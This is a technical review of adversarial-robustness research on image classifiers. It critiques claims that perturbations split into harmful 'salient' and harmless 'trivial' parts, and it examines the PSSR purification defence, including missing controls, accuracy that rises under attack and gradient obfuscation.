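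In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found that the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive depend on the dataset. Normally trained networks were most sensitive to high-frequency perturbations on CIFAR-10, but to low and middle frequencies on ImageNet and its smaller relative TinyImageNet. They argue that the common belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency grew out of experiments on CIFAR-10 in which blurring an adversarial image restored the right label. Theاopposite test would not be a fair comparison, because removing the low frequencies also removes most of what identifies the object. Fu and colleagues' masked image raises the same difficulty.

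Filtering δ itself and adding the result to a clean image avoids the problem. Huang, Lin and colleagues did this in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), using PGD perturbations and a normally trained ResNet18. The low-frequency and high-frequency parts each lowered accuracy on every dataset they tried. When the two bands were equally wide, the high frequencies lowered accuracy more on CIFAR-10, while the low frequencies lowered it more on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They conclude that an attack concentrates on the frequencies the particular network is sensitive to.

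*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the harm to middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks, and to low and middle frequencies in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The finding for convolutional networks conflicts with Huang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, probably because Chen, Yang and colleagues mostly filtered the whole adversarial image. Convolutional networks do badly even on clean images when only the lowest frequencies are left. Huang and colleagues' ResNet18 scored 17.93% on heavily blurred clean CIFAR-10 images, so an attack on those frequencies could not lower its accuracy much further.

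Chen, Yang and colleagues also ran a better-controlled test on CIFAR-10, combining the low frequencies of an adversarial image with the high frequencies of its clean original. Because the transform is linear, the result is exactly x + δ_low. As they raised the cutoff to include more of δ, accuracy fell gradually from its clean level to its level under attack, so no single band caused all the damage. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. PGD attacks on these models succeeded 79% of the time with low frequencies and 82% with high ones.

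The low-frequency part of a perturbation is not necessarily its robust component, even though low frequencies carry the broad shapes that people rely on. Huang and colleagues trained a network only on the low frequencies of CIFAR-10 images. It classified 92.03% of clean test images correctly but only 0.05% after a PGD attack, compared with 81.98% and 51.69% for an adversarially trained network. Features can be smooth, broad and predictive and still be easy to reverse, so a frequency band cannot replace the definition of a robust feature.

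### Separating activations inside the network

Ilyas and colleagues defined robustness for features, so it may make more sense to look for a robust part in the network's own features than in δ. Each layer of a convolutional network produces numbers, called activations, arranged in a stack of grids called channels. The activations of an adversarial image mix clean content with the effects of δ, just as the image does, but splitting them separates learned features instead of pixels.

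Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, sorted channels by how much noise they tolerate. They added random noise to each channel of the last convolutional layer and adjusted the amounts, σ, to minimise

cross-entropy for the true label + β · penalty

where the penalty grows as the noise departs from each channel's natural variation and β sets its weight. This is a form of the information bottleneck, a method that tries to keep only the information needed for a prediction. A channel counts as robust if its final noise variance exceeds the largest natural variance of any channel, and as non-robust otherwise.

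They tested the split on adversarially trained networks. For VGG-16, a standard architecture, the accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Images | All channels | Robust channels only | Non-robust channels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.73% | 99.87% | 34.82% |
| PGD | 44.71% | 99.38% | 20.64% |
| CW | 40.32% | 99.85% | 13.66% |

Choosing a subset of channels raised accuracy by 20 points even on clean images, so robustness alone does not explain why the robust channels look almost immune to attack. Kim, Lee and Ro fitted the noise separately for each image, with its true label in the loss, so the choice of channels carries information about the label. They chose the channels on the clean image and then applied the same choice to its adversarial version. A defender has neither the label nor the clean image, so could not obtain these accuracies.

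They also refitted the split on adversarial images and checked what the non-robust channels predicted when an attack succeeded. The prediction matched the network's wrong label for 93.43% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10 and 65.84% on Tiny-ImageNet. Here too, the result comes partly from the fitting, because a procedure that picks out channels supporting the true label will tend to leave behind channels supporting the wrong one.

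The boundary between robust and non-robust channels also depends on β. In some networks, the non-robust channels became more accurate than the robust ones when β was above 5. The robust channels are also vulnerable to attacks that target them. An attack that amplified their gradients cut the accuracy of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 to 35.9%, while the version that amplified the gradients of the non-robust channels cut it to 27.4%.

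In *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) built a defence that needs the true label only during training. It also uses the harmful activations, which earlier defences suppressed. The defence is a two-stage module inside an adversarially trained network.

1. A small network gives every activation a robustness score and turns the scores into a mask m with values close to 0 or 1. The robust part is f⁺ = m · f and the non-robust part is f⁻ = (1 − m) · f, where f is the full set of activations. During training, an auxiliary classifier must predict the true label from f⁺ and the most likely wrong label from f⁻.
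2. A second small network, R, computes a correction for the non-robust part, giving f̃⁻ = f⁻ + (1 − m) · R(f⁻). Its training goal is to make the auxiliary classifier predict the true label from f̃⁻. The later layers receive the sum f⁺ + f̃⁻.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, they passed each part to the later layers alone and measured accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Activations passed on | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
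|---|---|
| Robust part, f⁺ | 45.82% |
| Non-robust part, f⁻ | 28.39% |
| Non-robust part after correction, f̃⁻ | 44.52% |
| Both, f⁺ + f̃⁻ | 46.41% |

The correction recovered 16 points from activations that the module had selected for their association with the wrong label. R receives only f⁻ as input, so it cannot copy the answer from the values in f⁺. This is good evidence that the harmful activations still contain cues to the true class. Fu and colleagues remove the harmful pixels and look for such cues in what remains, so their method would discard these cues.

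However, this evidence is incomplete, because the mask depends on all the activations, including the robust ones, and the pattern of zeros in f⁻ may itself indicate the class. A control in which R received only the mask would show how much of the recovery comes from the values of the harmful activations.

The practical benefit is modest. Adding the corrected part to the robust part raised accuracy by 0.59 points in this test. When Kim, Cho and colleagues instead trained a version without the correction stage, it reached 44.96%, compared with 46.41% for the full module and 44.11% for ordinary adversarial training. The full module also lowered accuracy on clean images from 85.02% to 81.46%, which they attribute to its search for malicious activations in images that have none. The recovered cues concern the true class and come from the adversarial image, so they support a version of the masked-image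 reading but do not show that δ carries a signal of its own.

### A reversed use of "salient" and "trivial"

An earlier defence paper, *Salient Feature Extractor for Adversarial Defense on Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), uses these terms the other way round. It calls the feature related to the true class salient and the feature that misleads the classifier trivial, whereas Fu and colleagues call the misleading part salient.

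The objects also differ. The salient feature of an adversarial image x* is defined as h(x), the output of the network's last fully connected layer for the clean image x, and the trivial feature as h(x*), the same layer's output for x*. The salient feature is therefore the clean image's feature, not a portion of the perturbation. A generator network learns to reconstruct it from h(x*), and this defence restored the right label for about 90% of adversarial images on average. That figure measures the quality of the reconstruction, so it is not evidence for or against a robust trivial part of δ.

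*Understanding Adversarial Behavior of DNNs* (2019) uses "robust component" for one term in a measure of how well a network performs, not for part of a perturbation.

| Method | Unit of splitting | What is kept as useful | What is tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Pixel | Pixels with low saliency | Whether the true label survives or returns |
| He and colleagues | Direction in δ | The data part, for its transfer | Fooling rate on other networks |
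| Wang, Lin and colleagues | Group of interacting pixel blocks | Nothing | Where groups lie and which class score they change |
| Huang and colleagues | Frequency band of δ | Nothing | Accuracy on clean images with one band added |
| Kim, Lee and Ro | Channel | Channels that tolerate noise | Accuracy of the chosen channels under attack |
| Kim, Cho and colleagues | Single activation | Robust activations and corrected harmful ones | Accuracy of the defended network under attack |
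| Chen, Chen and colleagues | Whole feature vector | A reconstruction of the clean feature | Detection of attacks and recovery of the true label |

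## Testing whether the trivial part is harmless

The most direct evidence for the claim is an experiment in which Fu and colleagues added each part of a perturbation separately to the clean image. For each of three attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they compared the errors caused by the full δ, the salient part and the trivial part. In the text, they report only qualitatively that the salient part misled the classifiers to a degree "comparable to the full attack", while the trivial part did not "seriously strike the benign semantics". In one sentence they swap the labels, describing the "salient component" as the clean image plus the trivial perturbation. This is almost certainly a slip, but anyone repeating the experiment should check which image is which.

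They interpret the second finding as an invariance shared by the attacks, and explain it as "self-consistency with the original healthy distribution", meaning that the classifier treats an image with only the trivial part added much like a clean image. Many perturbations meet that condition. In *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), an adversarial perturbation changed the outputs of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 by 6.20 on average (root mean square), while Gaussian noise of the same nominal size changed them by 0.12. The trivial parts of the three attacks may therefore have nothing in common except their weak effect on the classifier.

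The experiment also counts only changed labels, so its accuracies don't show when a part of δ pushes steadily towards the error but is too weak to cause it, as in the eight-pixel classifier. Measuring the change in the true class's logit would show this effect.

### Errors from a few pixels

Sparse attacks, which try to cause an error by changing as few pixels as possible, make the strength of the salient part less surprising. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) treats the boundary between two classes as locally flat. It finds a nearby point on the boundary and computes w, the gradient at that point of the wrong class's score minus the true class's score. It then changes the pixel value with the largest absolute entry in w until the image reaches the flat boundary. If the value reaches the end of its valid range first, the attack moves on to the value with the next largest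 entry. If the real boundary curves away and the label has not changed, the attack starts again from the new image.

This fooled a LeNet on 99.93% of MNIST images, with a median of 1.66% of pixels changed. On CIFAR-10 it fooled a ResNet18 every time, with a median of 1.27%. Both medians come to about 13 pixels. For four ImageNet networks, the medians were between 0.14% and 0.29%. Setting the same number of randomly chosen values to black or full brightness fooled those four networks on only 10% to 18% of images.

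SparseFool can change a pixel by far more than 8 steps out of 255, so these numbers do not apply directly to the perturbations that Fu and colleagues split. *AutoAdversary* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) is a closer match because it limits the size of each change as well as the number. Its attack multiplies the perturbation by a mask that a small trainable network produces, and adjusts both together to reach a chosen target class while changing as few values as possible. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, it succeeded on every image while changing an average of 320 of the 3,072 colour values, or 10.4%. At 16/255 it needed to change only 4.3%. The saliency rule would select about 23% of pixels as salient in the bell-curve classifier described earlier. If it selects a similar share in a real network, and selects reasonably well, the salient part is more than large enough to contain a complete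 attack.

Saliency is not the best way to find these pixels, though. Li and colleagues also ran JSMA, an older attack that chooses pixels by its own saliency score. At the same limit, it changed 441 values on average and reached the target class on only 78.9% of images. A gradient mask may therefore put some of the pixels most useful to an attack in the trivial part.

Sparse attacks also expose a weakness in the harmlessness test. If an attack changed only pixels that the mask selects, the trivial part of δ would be zero everywhere, so it would pass the test because it was empty.

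### Removing the salient pixels

In their other experiments, Fu and colleagues classified masked images. In the example of a handwritten 1, masking lowered the clean digit's probability of being a 1 from 99.6% to 90.3%, and the three masked adversarial digits scored 62.0%, 55.8% and 48.4%.

They conclude that dropping pixels has "almost no impact on the natural samples", but the size of the impact depends on the scale used. Masking the clean digit reduced the odds in favour of the true class from about 249:1 to about 9:1. With softmax, differences between logits correspond to the logarithm of the odds, which fell by 3.3 in natural logarithms. This drop is larger than the further 1.7 to 2.3 that separates the masked clean digit from the masked adversarial ones.

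A probability of 48.4% for the true label doesn't alone establish that the classifier chose it, since another class could have had up to 51.6%. The example also suits the method, because a 1 has little ink and zeroing a pixel of the black background removes none of the digit.

Accuracy over whole test sets is a better guide. The table gives the results for removal without the generator that completes the defence. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

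| Dataset | Clean, intact | PGD, intact | PGD, masked | AutoAttack, intact | AutoAttack, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.30% | 0.48% | 31.24% | 0.00% | 15.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.89% | 1.37% | 26.41% | 0.00% | 21.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.34% | 2.71% | 20.86% | 0.00% | 21.04% |

Removal restores 29% to 31% of the accuracy lost to PGD on each dataset, but the classifiers still mislabel 69% to 79% of the masked PGD images and 79% to 85% of the masked AutoAttack images. On MNIST, accuracy on masked AutoAttack images is 15.36%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Across all three datasets and six attacks, removal raised accuracy above 50% only for FGSM on MNIST, from 39.72% to 62.22%.

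The CIFAR-100 results best support the idea that what remains after masking is attack-invariant. Before masking, accuracy ranged from 0% under AutoAttack to 16.78% under an iterative version of FGSM with momentum. After masking, it was between 20.86% and 22.51% for five of the six attacks and 30.07% for CW. Masked accuracies varied more on MNIST, from 15% to 62%. Even on CIFAR-100, the similarity may not come from δ. All the attacks start from the same photographs, so the accuracies would also be similar if the classifier's answer depended mainly on the clean content outside the masks.

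In the comparison of components, the 29.96% for CW on CIFAR-10 after masking may come from a different kind of attack than the rest of its row. The comparison gives 0.00% before masking, but the main white-box results, in which the attacker has full access to the network, give 7.41% for the same undefended classifier. The 0.00% and the figure for the complete defence in the same column both match the black-box results, where the attacker works from a substitute network.

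The results for masked clean images are also odd. Accuracy fell from 60.34% to 58.09% on CIFAR-100 but stayed at exactly 99.30% on MNIST and 88.89% on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 test images, two decimal places give the exact number of correct predictions, so masking must have corrected exactly as many predictions as it broke, or changed none. That would be surprising on CIFAR-10, where the masks concentrate on the object. These two entries may instead be for unmasked images.

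Taken at face value, though, the entries are a problem for the claim. According to them, a CIFAR-10 classifier gets 88.89% of masked clean images right but only 26.41% of masked PGD images, a gap of 62 points. The trivial part of δ could be causing the errors, which would make it far from harmless once the salient content is missing. Or the masks computed from adversarial images could be deleting more of the object than the masks computed from clean ones.

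Fu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.9 to 2 and found 1.5 to be best, but this result doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In the bell-curve classifier, α = 0.9 removes 47% of the pixels and α = 2 removes 11%. We would expect a peak in between from any reasonable ranking of pixels, because a low threshold deletes too much of the object and a high one leaves too much of the attack in place. Fu and colleagues infer from the peak that the "activations of natural samples are relatively uniform", but they measured accuracy on attacked images, which is little evidence of how saliency is spread over clean ones.

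### The missing controls

Four controls would make these experiments much easier to interpret.

| Control | Comparison | Reported by Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random mask of equal size | The trivial pixels against the same number of random pixels | No |
| Equal norm | The trivial part, rescaled to the size of the salient part, against the salient part | No |
| Same mask on the clean image | M_t·x against M_t·x_adv | In part: they masked clean images, but with masks computed from those images |
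| Attack confined to the trivial pixels | The trivial part of δ against a new perturbation on the same pixels | No |

A random mask tests whether the saliency map contributes anything. In the bell-curve classifier, the trivial pixels make up 77% of the image but account for 51% of the effect of FGSM, while a random 77% of pixels would account for 77%. If a real network showed no such difference, the trivial part would be harmless only because it leaves out some of the perturbation. Removal needs the same control because blanking random pixels might also disrupt an attack, and only the gain over random blanking is due to saliency.

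The closest existing evidence suggests that it matters a lot which pixel values an attack changes. When Li and colleagues restricted their attack to randomly chosen pixel values, it reached the target class on only 23.4% of images, even though it changed an average of 983 values, three times as many as the full method. A saliency mask would therefore probably beat a random one. That result would support the claim that the salient part dominates, but it wouldn't show that the trivial part has any robustness of its own.

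Rescaling tests whether the trivial part is harmless because of its direction or because it is small. The result will differ between attacks. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, so the trivial part, with 77% of the pixels, has an L2 norm about 1.8 times that of the salient part. Shrinking it to equal size would make it look even more harmless, reducing its share of the full effect from 51% to 28%. With an L2 attack, the salient part is larger by a factor of about 1.5, and enlarging the trivial part to match would raise its share from 30% to 46%. These values are for the bell-curve classifier, and a real network might behave differently. If a modest enlargement made the trivial part harmful, it would be only a weak attack.

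Masking the clean image with the mask from its adversarial version is the easiest control and probably the most useful. The two masked images, M_t·x and M_t·x + M_t·δ, then have the same parts removed, so any difference in the classifier's output comes from the trivial part of δ. If the masked clean image scores higher, the trivial part is still harmful. If they score the same, the recovery comes wholly from clean content. Only a higher score for the masked adversarial image would suggest that the trivial part helps the classifier find the true class.

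Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, avoid the holes by subtracting δ from one small square region of the adversarial image at a time, which leaves the clean content in place. They record how far the true class's logit rises and the target class's logit falls. They use the ratio of the two changes to determine whether δ in that region mainly suppresses the true class, mainly promotes the target, or does both.

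In the two-part split, subtracting the salient part of δ from the adversarial image gives x + M_t·δ, the same image that Fu and colleagues made by adding the trivial part to the clean image. Subtracting the trivial part gives x + M_s·δ. They already had all the images needed for this analysis, and the only thing missing from their report is the logits. The logits would also show whether the trivial part raised the target class's score without changing the label, which matters for the interpretation that δ carries a signal for that class.

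The test would have to keep negative values, which Xu and colleagues replace with a small positive constant because an attacker has no use for regions where δ raises the true class's score. Those regions would be the most relevant to the claim about a robust component.

An attack confined to the trivial pixels asks whether those pixels are safe or whether one particular perturbation happened to be weak there. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, ran PGD on random subsets of an image's colour values. Against a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, success dropped substantially only when the subset was smaller than about 10% of the values. With size limits on the L-infinity or L2 norm, success depended almost entirely on one quantity:

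ε · (d/n)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here d is the number of values the attacker may change, n is the total, and p is the norm that limits δ. The formula can be explained with a linear model, where a perturbation of size ε can change a weighted sum by at most ε times the q-norm of the weights on those d values. For typical weights, that norm grows as d^(1/q). An attacker who can change only half the values therefore needs twice the ε under an L-infinity limit, where q is 1, but only about 1.4 times the ε under an L2 limit, where q is 2.

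By this rule, an L-infinity attack on a random 77% of the values at 8/255 would be about as strong as an attack on all of them at 6.2/255. The trivial pixels are less sensitive than random ones, so this figure overestimates the strength of an attack on them. If we instead use their 51% share of the effect in the bell-curve classifier, the equivalent is about 4.1/255. He and colleagues fooled a ResNet18 on 68.3% of CIFAR-10 images with a limit of about 4/255. A new attack on the trivial pixels alone would therefore probably mislead an undefended classifier on many images, perhaps most.

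If a new attack restricted to the trivial pixels fooled the network, while the trivial part of the original δ was harmless, comparing the two perturbations would show whether the original changes to those pixels relied on the changes elsewhere. In a linear model, FGSM makes the same changes to the trivial pixels whether or not it can also change the salient ones, so the two perturbations would be identical. In a deep network, a large difference would mean that the original changes did rely on the others. If the new attack also failed, the network would be insensitive to the trivial pixels, and there would be no need to suppose that δ contained anything protective.

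### Perturbations that a network ignores

A perturbation isn't necessarily harmless just because the label stays correct. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) shows an image where changing one pixel didn't change the label but lowered the network's confidence from 99% to 52%. The effect on the last layers was at least as strong as in a successful attack. In another image, the effect spread in a similar way but confidence fell by only one point, so even a harmless change can greatly disturb a network's internal activity.

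At the other extreme are changes with no effect whatever on the output, which Chen, Li and colleagues show how to construct. Suppose the first layer of a network multiplies the image x by a matrix A with m rows and n columns. A perturbation v leaves the layer's output unchanged whenever

A(x + v) = Ax, which means Av = 0

The later layers then receive the same numbers as before, so the network gives the same answer however large v is. The solutions form the nullspace of A, a linear space with n − rank(A) dimensions. In a trained network this is usually n − m when n is larger than m. A fully connected first layer that turned the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 500 numbers would be unaffected by changes along 2,572 independent directions.

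Later layers can add to the set, because a ReLU unit that outputs zero still outputs zero after any change that keeps its input at or below zero. These additions depend on the image, while the first layer's nullspace is the same for every image.

The experiments match the theory. When Chen, Li and colleagues added perturbations from the nullspace to CIFAR-10 images, the outputs of a ResNet-50 changed by less than 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. This was still true when they made the perturbations 32 times as large. Gaussian noise enlarged by the same factor changed the outputs by 5.00.

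Many convolutional networks have no exact nullspace in the first layer, because that layer produces more numbers than it receives. The direction that affects such a layer least is the eigenvector of AᵀA with the smallest eigenvalue. Perturbations along such directions changed the outputs by 0.0003 to 0.0105 over the same range of sizes.

Any perturbation δ then splits into a part inside the nullspace, δ∥, and a part perpendicular to it, δ⊥. Since Aδ∥ = 0, the attack works exactly as well with δ⊥ alone. δ∥ is strictly harmless but offers no protection, since adding it to a clean image or removing it from an adversarial one doesn't change the model's output.

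A mask that assigns whole pixels to one side or the other cannot make the strict division, because a harmless change can involve important pixels. Suppose a classifier's score is 2a − b, where a and b are the brightness of two pixels. Raising a by 0.1 and b by 0.2 changes the score by 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, even though the score depends on both pixels.

A harmless component of this kind is a by-product of the attack's method. The attacker follows a gradient of the form Aᵀg, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. For any v in the nullspace of A, v · Aᵀg = (Av) · g = 0, so the gradient contains no harmless component. FGSM introduces one when it replaces every entry of the gradient with +ε or −ε, and PGD can introduce more through its random starting point. The attacked network gives identical outputs with and without this component, so it can extract no information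 from it about any class.

A perturbation from one network's nullspace usually changes another network's outputs considerably, and Chen, Li and colleagues propose using this as a fingerprint to identify models. They also used large harmless perturbations to make photographs hard for people to recognise, while a ResNet-50 classified them exactly as before. A pattern that people can plainly see may therefore have no effect on a particular network. Similarly, a trivial part that is harmless to the network under attack could still contain a signal for a class, and testing this would require training a second network on it.

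## Testing a defence built on the trivial part

Deleting the salient pixels leaves the classifier wrong about most attacked images, so Fu and colleagues add a network that fills in the missing content. They call the complete defence Pixel Surgery and Semantic Regeneration (PSSR). On CIFAR-10, PSSR correctly labels 86.03% of images under PGD and 82.48% under AutoAttack, while the undefended classifier fails on almost all of them. These results seem to be the best evidence for their claim, but how strong that evidence is depends on how much of the accuracy comes from the trivial pixels and whether the attacks took the defence into account.

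### How the defence works

PSSR is a purification method, which means that it leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans each image before the classifier labels it.

1. The defence computes a saliency map from the classifier's gradient and sets the salient pixels to zero.
2. A generator, E, turns the masked image into a complete one.
3. The classifier labels the generator's output.

The generator is half of a conditional generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. The other half, a discriminator D, receives the masked image m together with either the real clean image or the generated one, and has to tell which of the two it has. Training adjusts D to raise the average of

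log D(m, x) + log(1 − D(m, E(m)))

and adjusts E to lower it, which happens when D mistakes generated images for real ones. This is the adversarial loss, L_adv. The generator's full loss has three more terms:

L = L_adv + L_query + L_pc + 0.5 · L_ARD

The pixel loss L_pc is the sum of the absolute differences between the generated image and the clean one. The query loss L_query is the classifier's cross-entropy on the generated image against the true label. For the consistency loss L_ARD, Fu and colleagues apply dropout to the generator's output twice, producing two copies with random values set to zero. They then compare the classifier's probabilities for each copy with those for the clean image, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree.

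The query loss makes any success harder to interpret, because it rewards the generator for any change that makes the classifier predict the true label, whether or not the change restores something a person would recognise. The generator may therefore learn to add its own helpful perturbation. Testing the generated images on a different classifier would be a simple check, but Fu and colleagues do not report one.

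They trained the generator on FGSM and PGD and treated AutoAttack and CW as unknown attacks. They also counted two variants of the training attacks as known: BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps, and MIM, which adds momentum to BIM. AutoAttack partly overlaps with the training attacks because it includes two versions of PGD, so CW is the better test of whether the defence generalizes.

The formulas also don't make clear what the generator receives. In the adversarial, pixel and query losses, it takes the clean image x as a second input, and the text describes x as a condition for the generator. But a defender never has x. E is unlikely to have had x during testing, because it could then have copied x, yet the defence lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 88.89% to 81.56%. Using the incoming adversarial image in place of x would give the salient pixels back to the generator, which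 would make removing them pointless. Most likely only the discriminator receives x, as is common in image-to-image translation networks. This fits the consistency loss and the example images, in which E takes only the masked image.

Fu, Ma and Zhang (2025) published a journal version, *Remove to Regenerate: Boosting Adversarial Generalization With Attack Invariance*, whose subtitle keeps the earlier paper's emphasis on invariance.

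### What removal adds to the generator

Fu and colleagues also gave the generator the whole adversarial image, with nothing removed. This shows how much of the defence's accuracy depends on splitting the perturbation.

| Dataset | Attack | Generator alone | Removal and generator | With consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 77.32% | 78.94% | 81.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 77.10% | 85.62% | 86.03% |
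| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 73.05% | 71.11% | 82.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 41.98% | 42.13% | 44.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 36.68% | 38.58% | 40.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | 28.67% | 30.45% | 31.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | CW | 43.80% | 41.76% | 44.38% |

Most of the defence's accuracy comes from the generator. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the generator alone raises accuracy from zero to 73.05%, whereas removal alone reaches 21.12%. Adding removal to the generator lowers accuracy by 1.94 points, and adding the consistency loss raises it by 11.37.

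Across the three datasets, adding removal to the generator raised accuracy by an average of 6.1 points against the four known attacks but by less than half a point against the two unknown ones, AutoAttack and CW. This is evidence against the idea that the trivial pixels contain what all attacks have in common. If they did, removal should be especially useful against attacks the generator has never seen. Against AutoAttack, removal lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 1.8 on each of the other datasets. Against CW, it raised accuracy by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on MNIST. The 3.4-point gain is doubtful as a white-box result, because that column of the ablation appears to contain black-box figures.

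These differences are small enough that retraining the generator might reverse some of them, and Fu and colleagues do not report repeated runs. But the gains against known attacks are larger and more consistent, especially on the two CIFAR datasets, where they average 8.7 points. Removal seems to help the generator mainly with the kinds of perturbation it was trained on.

Testing the generator with the consistency loss but without removal would also have been informative. This version might match the complete defence, since the consistency loss accounts for most of the final improvement under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Another useful comparison would have been a generator trained to fill in randomly chosen pixels. Blanking part of any image forces a generator to rely on the general appearance of objects, which could weaken an attack even if the mask had nothing to do with saliency.

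### Accuracy that rises under attack

The complete defence is more accurate on attacked CIFAR-10 images than on clean ones. Its accuracy is 81.56% on clean images, 82.48% under AutoAttack, 84.87% under FGSM and 86.03% under PGD. An attack on the whole system should not raise accuracy, because the attacker can always choose δ = 0. Every clean image that the defence gets wrong is therefore already a successful attack, and accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation cannot exceed clean accuracy. On 10,000 test images, PGD must have corrected at least 447 of the defence's mistakes.

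The most likely explanation is that Fu and colleagues attacked the classifier alone and then passed the finished adversarial images through the defence. Such an attack is white-box for the classifier but doesn't take the generator into account. Their black-box results fit this explanation. An attacker with full access can do everything that one without access can, so accuracy should be lower under white-box attacks. On CIFAR-100, accuracy is higher in the white-box test for all six attacks. Under AutoAttack, for example, the defence scores 31.74% in the white-box test and 21.86% in the black-box test. On CIFAR-10, white-box accuracy is also higher for AutoAttack (82.48% against 72.76%) and PGD (86.03% against 78.31%).

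The figures for competing defences are also suspicious. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against accuracy on attacked ones, and it has no preprocessing step that an attacker could overlook. Yet Fu and colleagues list its CIFAR-10 accuracy as higher under attack (81.24% under PGD and 74.61% under AutoAttack) than on clean images (58.89%). *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, gives 83.22% on clean images, 54.97% under PGD and 48.97% under AutoAttack, so accuracy falls under attack, as we would expect. The earlier figures would make sense if the attack images came from a different network.

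Further evidence comes from a defence that Fu and colleagues use for comparison, described in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021). Fu and colleagues write that they copied competitors' results from the original papers "under the same protocol", and their CIFAR-10 entries for this defence exactly match the original ones under PGD, AutoAttack and CW. But Zhou, Liu and colleagues separately report attacks that use knowledge of their preprocessing network, under the heading of leaked defences. If the protocol was the same, the main results for PSSR also come from attacks that did not take the preprocessing into account.

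One possible reason such an attack makes images easier to label is that the generator trained on more attacked images than clean ones and became better at restoring them. The generator may also have learned the attack's typical patterns and used them to infer the true label y from the perturbation δ. This is possible because an untargeted attack follows the gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y), which depends on y. Researchers call this label leaking.

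Ma and colleagues show how misleading high accuracy of this kind can be. They trained a WideResNet on FGSM images from CIFAR-10. It correctly labelled 72.20% of clean images and 91.63% of FGSM images, but only 0.01% of PGD images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 46.45% on clean images, 88.24% on FGSM images and 0.15% on PGD images. In both cases, the network had learned to recognise one attack but had almost no resistance to a slightly different one.

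PSSR does not collapse in this way, but it shows a hint of the same problem. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 86.03% under PGD, which was in the training set, and 71.30% under BIM, which apparently was not. PGD is essentially BIM with a random starting point, so the accuracy of an attack-invariant defence should not differ by about 15 points between them.

The ablation suggests that any leak might come from the removal step. Without removal, the generator is about equally accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and PGD images, at 77.32% and 77.10%. With removal, its accuracy is 6.7 points higher on PGD images than on clean ones. The mask comes from the classifier's gradient at the adversarial image, so the positions of the blanked pixels could carry information about the class or the attack. The control suggested earlier for the classifier, which applies the adversarial image's mask to the clean version,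 would test the generator too. If the generator restored that image just as well, the trivial part of δ would contribute nothing.

Label leaking would make δ contain information about the true class rather than a target class. It would still be a poor basis for a defence, because the information comes from the attacker computing δ from y, and an attacker who knows that a generator uses δ can choose a different perturbation.

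### Obfuscated gradients

Most strong attacks follow gradients, so a defence can appear robust merely because it makes the gradient useless. The adversarial examples still exist, but the attack does not find them. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation or gradient masking.

Suppose a defence for the eight-pixel classifier from earlier first rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1. A very small change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient of the score with respect to the image is zero and gives FGSM no direction. FGSM therefore can't find the earlier perturbation with ε = 0.1, but the perturbation still works if the clean pixel values are multiples of 0.1. Rounding then leaves it unchanged, and the score falls from 0.5 to −0.5 as before.

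PSSR's mask has a similar effect. A pixel is either above the saliency threshold or below it, and a tiny change rarely moves it across. Differentiating through the mask therefore doesn't show an attacker that a slightly larger change could make the defence delete a useful pixel or keep a harmful one.

A standard way round this problem is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let g be the preprocessing and f the classifier. The attacker runs the image through the real defence to get f(g(x)), but when computing the gradient pretends that g returns its input unchanged:

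∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

This approximation is reasonable because a purifier is supposed to return an image close to its input. In the rounding example, it lets the attacker recover the weights w and find the perturbation immediately.

Some purifiers add random noise or use random masks, so the gradient changes each time the defence runs. The attacker can average the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

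Fu and colleagues tested PSSR against BPDA once on each dataset:

| Dataset | Clean images | PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.30% | 98.92% | 94.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.56% | 86.03% | 52.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.54% | 40.12% | 23.83% |

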